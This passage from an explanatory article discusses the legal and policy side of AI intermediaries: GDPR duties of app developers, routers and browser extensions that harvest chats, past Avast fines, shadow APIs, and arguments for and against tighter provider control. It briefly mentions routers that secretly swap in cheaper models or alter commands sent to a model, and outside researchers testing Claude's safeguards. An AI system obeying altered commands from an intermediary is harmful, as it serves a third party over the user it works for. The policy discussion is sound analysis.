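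The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, assigns responsibility according to who decides why and how to use personal data. That person or company is the controller. The housing app's developer is normally the controller of its users' messages, so it must have a legal basis for using them and tell people what it does with them. A model provider or router that only follows the developer's instructions is a processor, with fewer duties. If a router's operator starts using the messages for its own purposes, the operator becomes a controller for that use.

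A publisher whose extension copies chats to sell marketing data is also a controller. It can't pass responsibility to OpenAI or Google by pointing out that the conversation took place on their sites.

Regulators have punished this kind of business before, although the best-known case concerned browsing histories. The security company Avast collected them through its antivirus software and browser extensions, and its subsidiary Jumpshot sold data derived from these histories. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission required Avast to pay $16.5 million and banned it from selling browsing data for advertising. The Czech data protection authority fined Avast 351 million crowns, about €14 million, under the GDPR.

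As with Avast, people installed Urban VPN for privacy and its publisher collected their data. The published reports on Urban VPN and the other extensions describe removals from stores, but no fine or court order. Avast was also a large company with a known address. Most of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified had no transparent operator, so a regulator would first have to find out who runs them before it could fine anyone.

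### The argument over tighter control

The first argument for giving providers more control is accountability, since a provider that can tell a wrapper's users apart can act against one of them alone. If it also knows that a user is a child, it can apply the protections it already has on its own site. Customers who can reach only authorised sellers are also less likely to get a cheaper model than they requested or an altered command.

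However, a single provider has limited control. FoloToy's bear went back on sale without OpenAI's model, so the suspension protected OpenAI's reputation more reliably than children. A rule covering every toy would still have applied to the bear after it changed suppliers.

Providers also have a competitive interest in these rules, because they sell products that compete with the wrappers built on their models. Anthropic's ban on routing requests through consumer subscriptions affects outside agents, while Anthropic offers individuals its own app, Claude Code. A company can reasonably stop resellers from sharing out a subscription meant for one person. But the same power would let it make a rival's product more expensive or shut it out, and outsiders could struggle to tell which motive led to a decision.

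Tighter control would also give providers more information about people who may not want to share it. Xie and colleagues describe proxies designed to prevent this, which replace sensitive details in a prompt before the provider sees it and restore them in the answer. A rule against altering prompts would ban these proxies along with dishonest routers.

Closing shadow APIs without offering an alternative would also end some research, because many of the researchers who used them had restricted official access. Anthropic's policy also forbids deliberately bypassing Claude's safeguards without the company's permission, so outside researchers who want to test whether Claude's safety training works may need approval from the company whose claims they are checking.

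People also use intermediaries to change products in ways the provider dislikes. If OpenAI could keep every extension off its pages, it would stop the ones that steal chats, but it could also stop ad blockers from working and protect its own advertising income. Routers offer users a similar freedom, and 23 of the 25 popular agents and chat programs that Luo and colleagues checked let users supply their own key or a different address for the model.

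Signed responses would preserve more of this freedom than a ban. People could keep using a router of their choice without the provider's approval, and still refuse any command the router had altered. But the provider has to sign the responses, and it has little commercial reason to do so unless large customers or regulators demand it.
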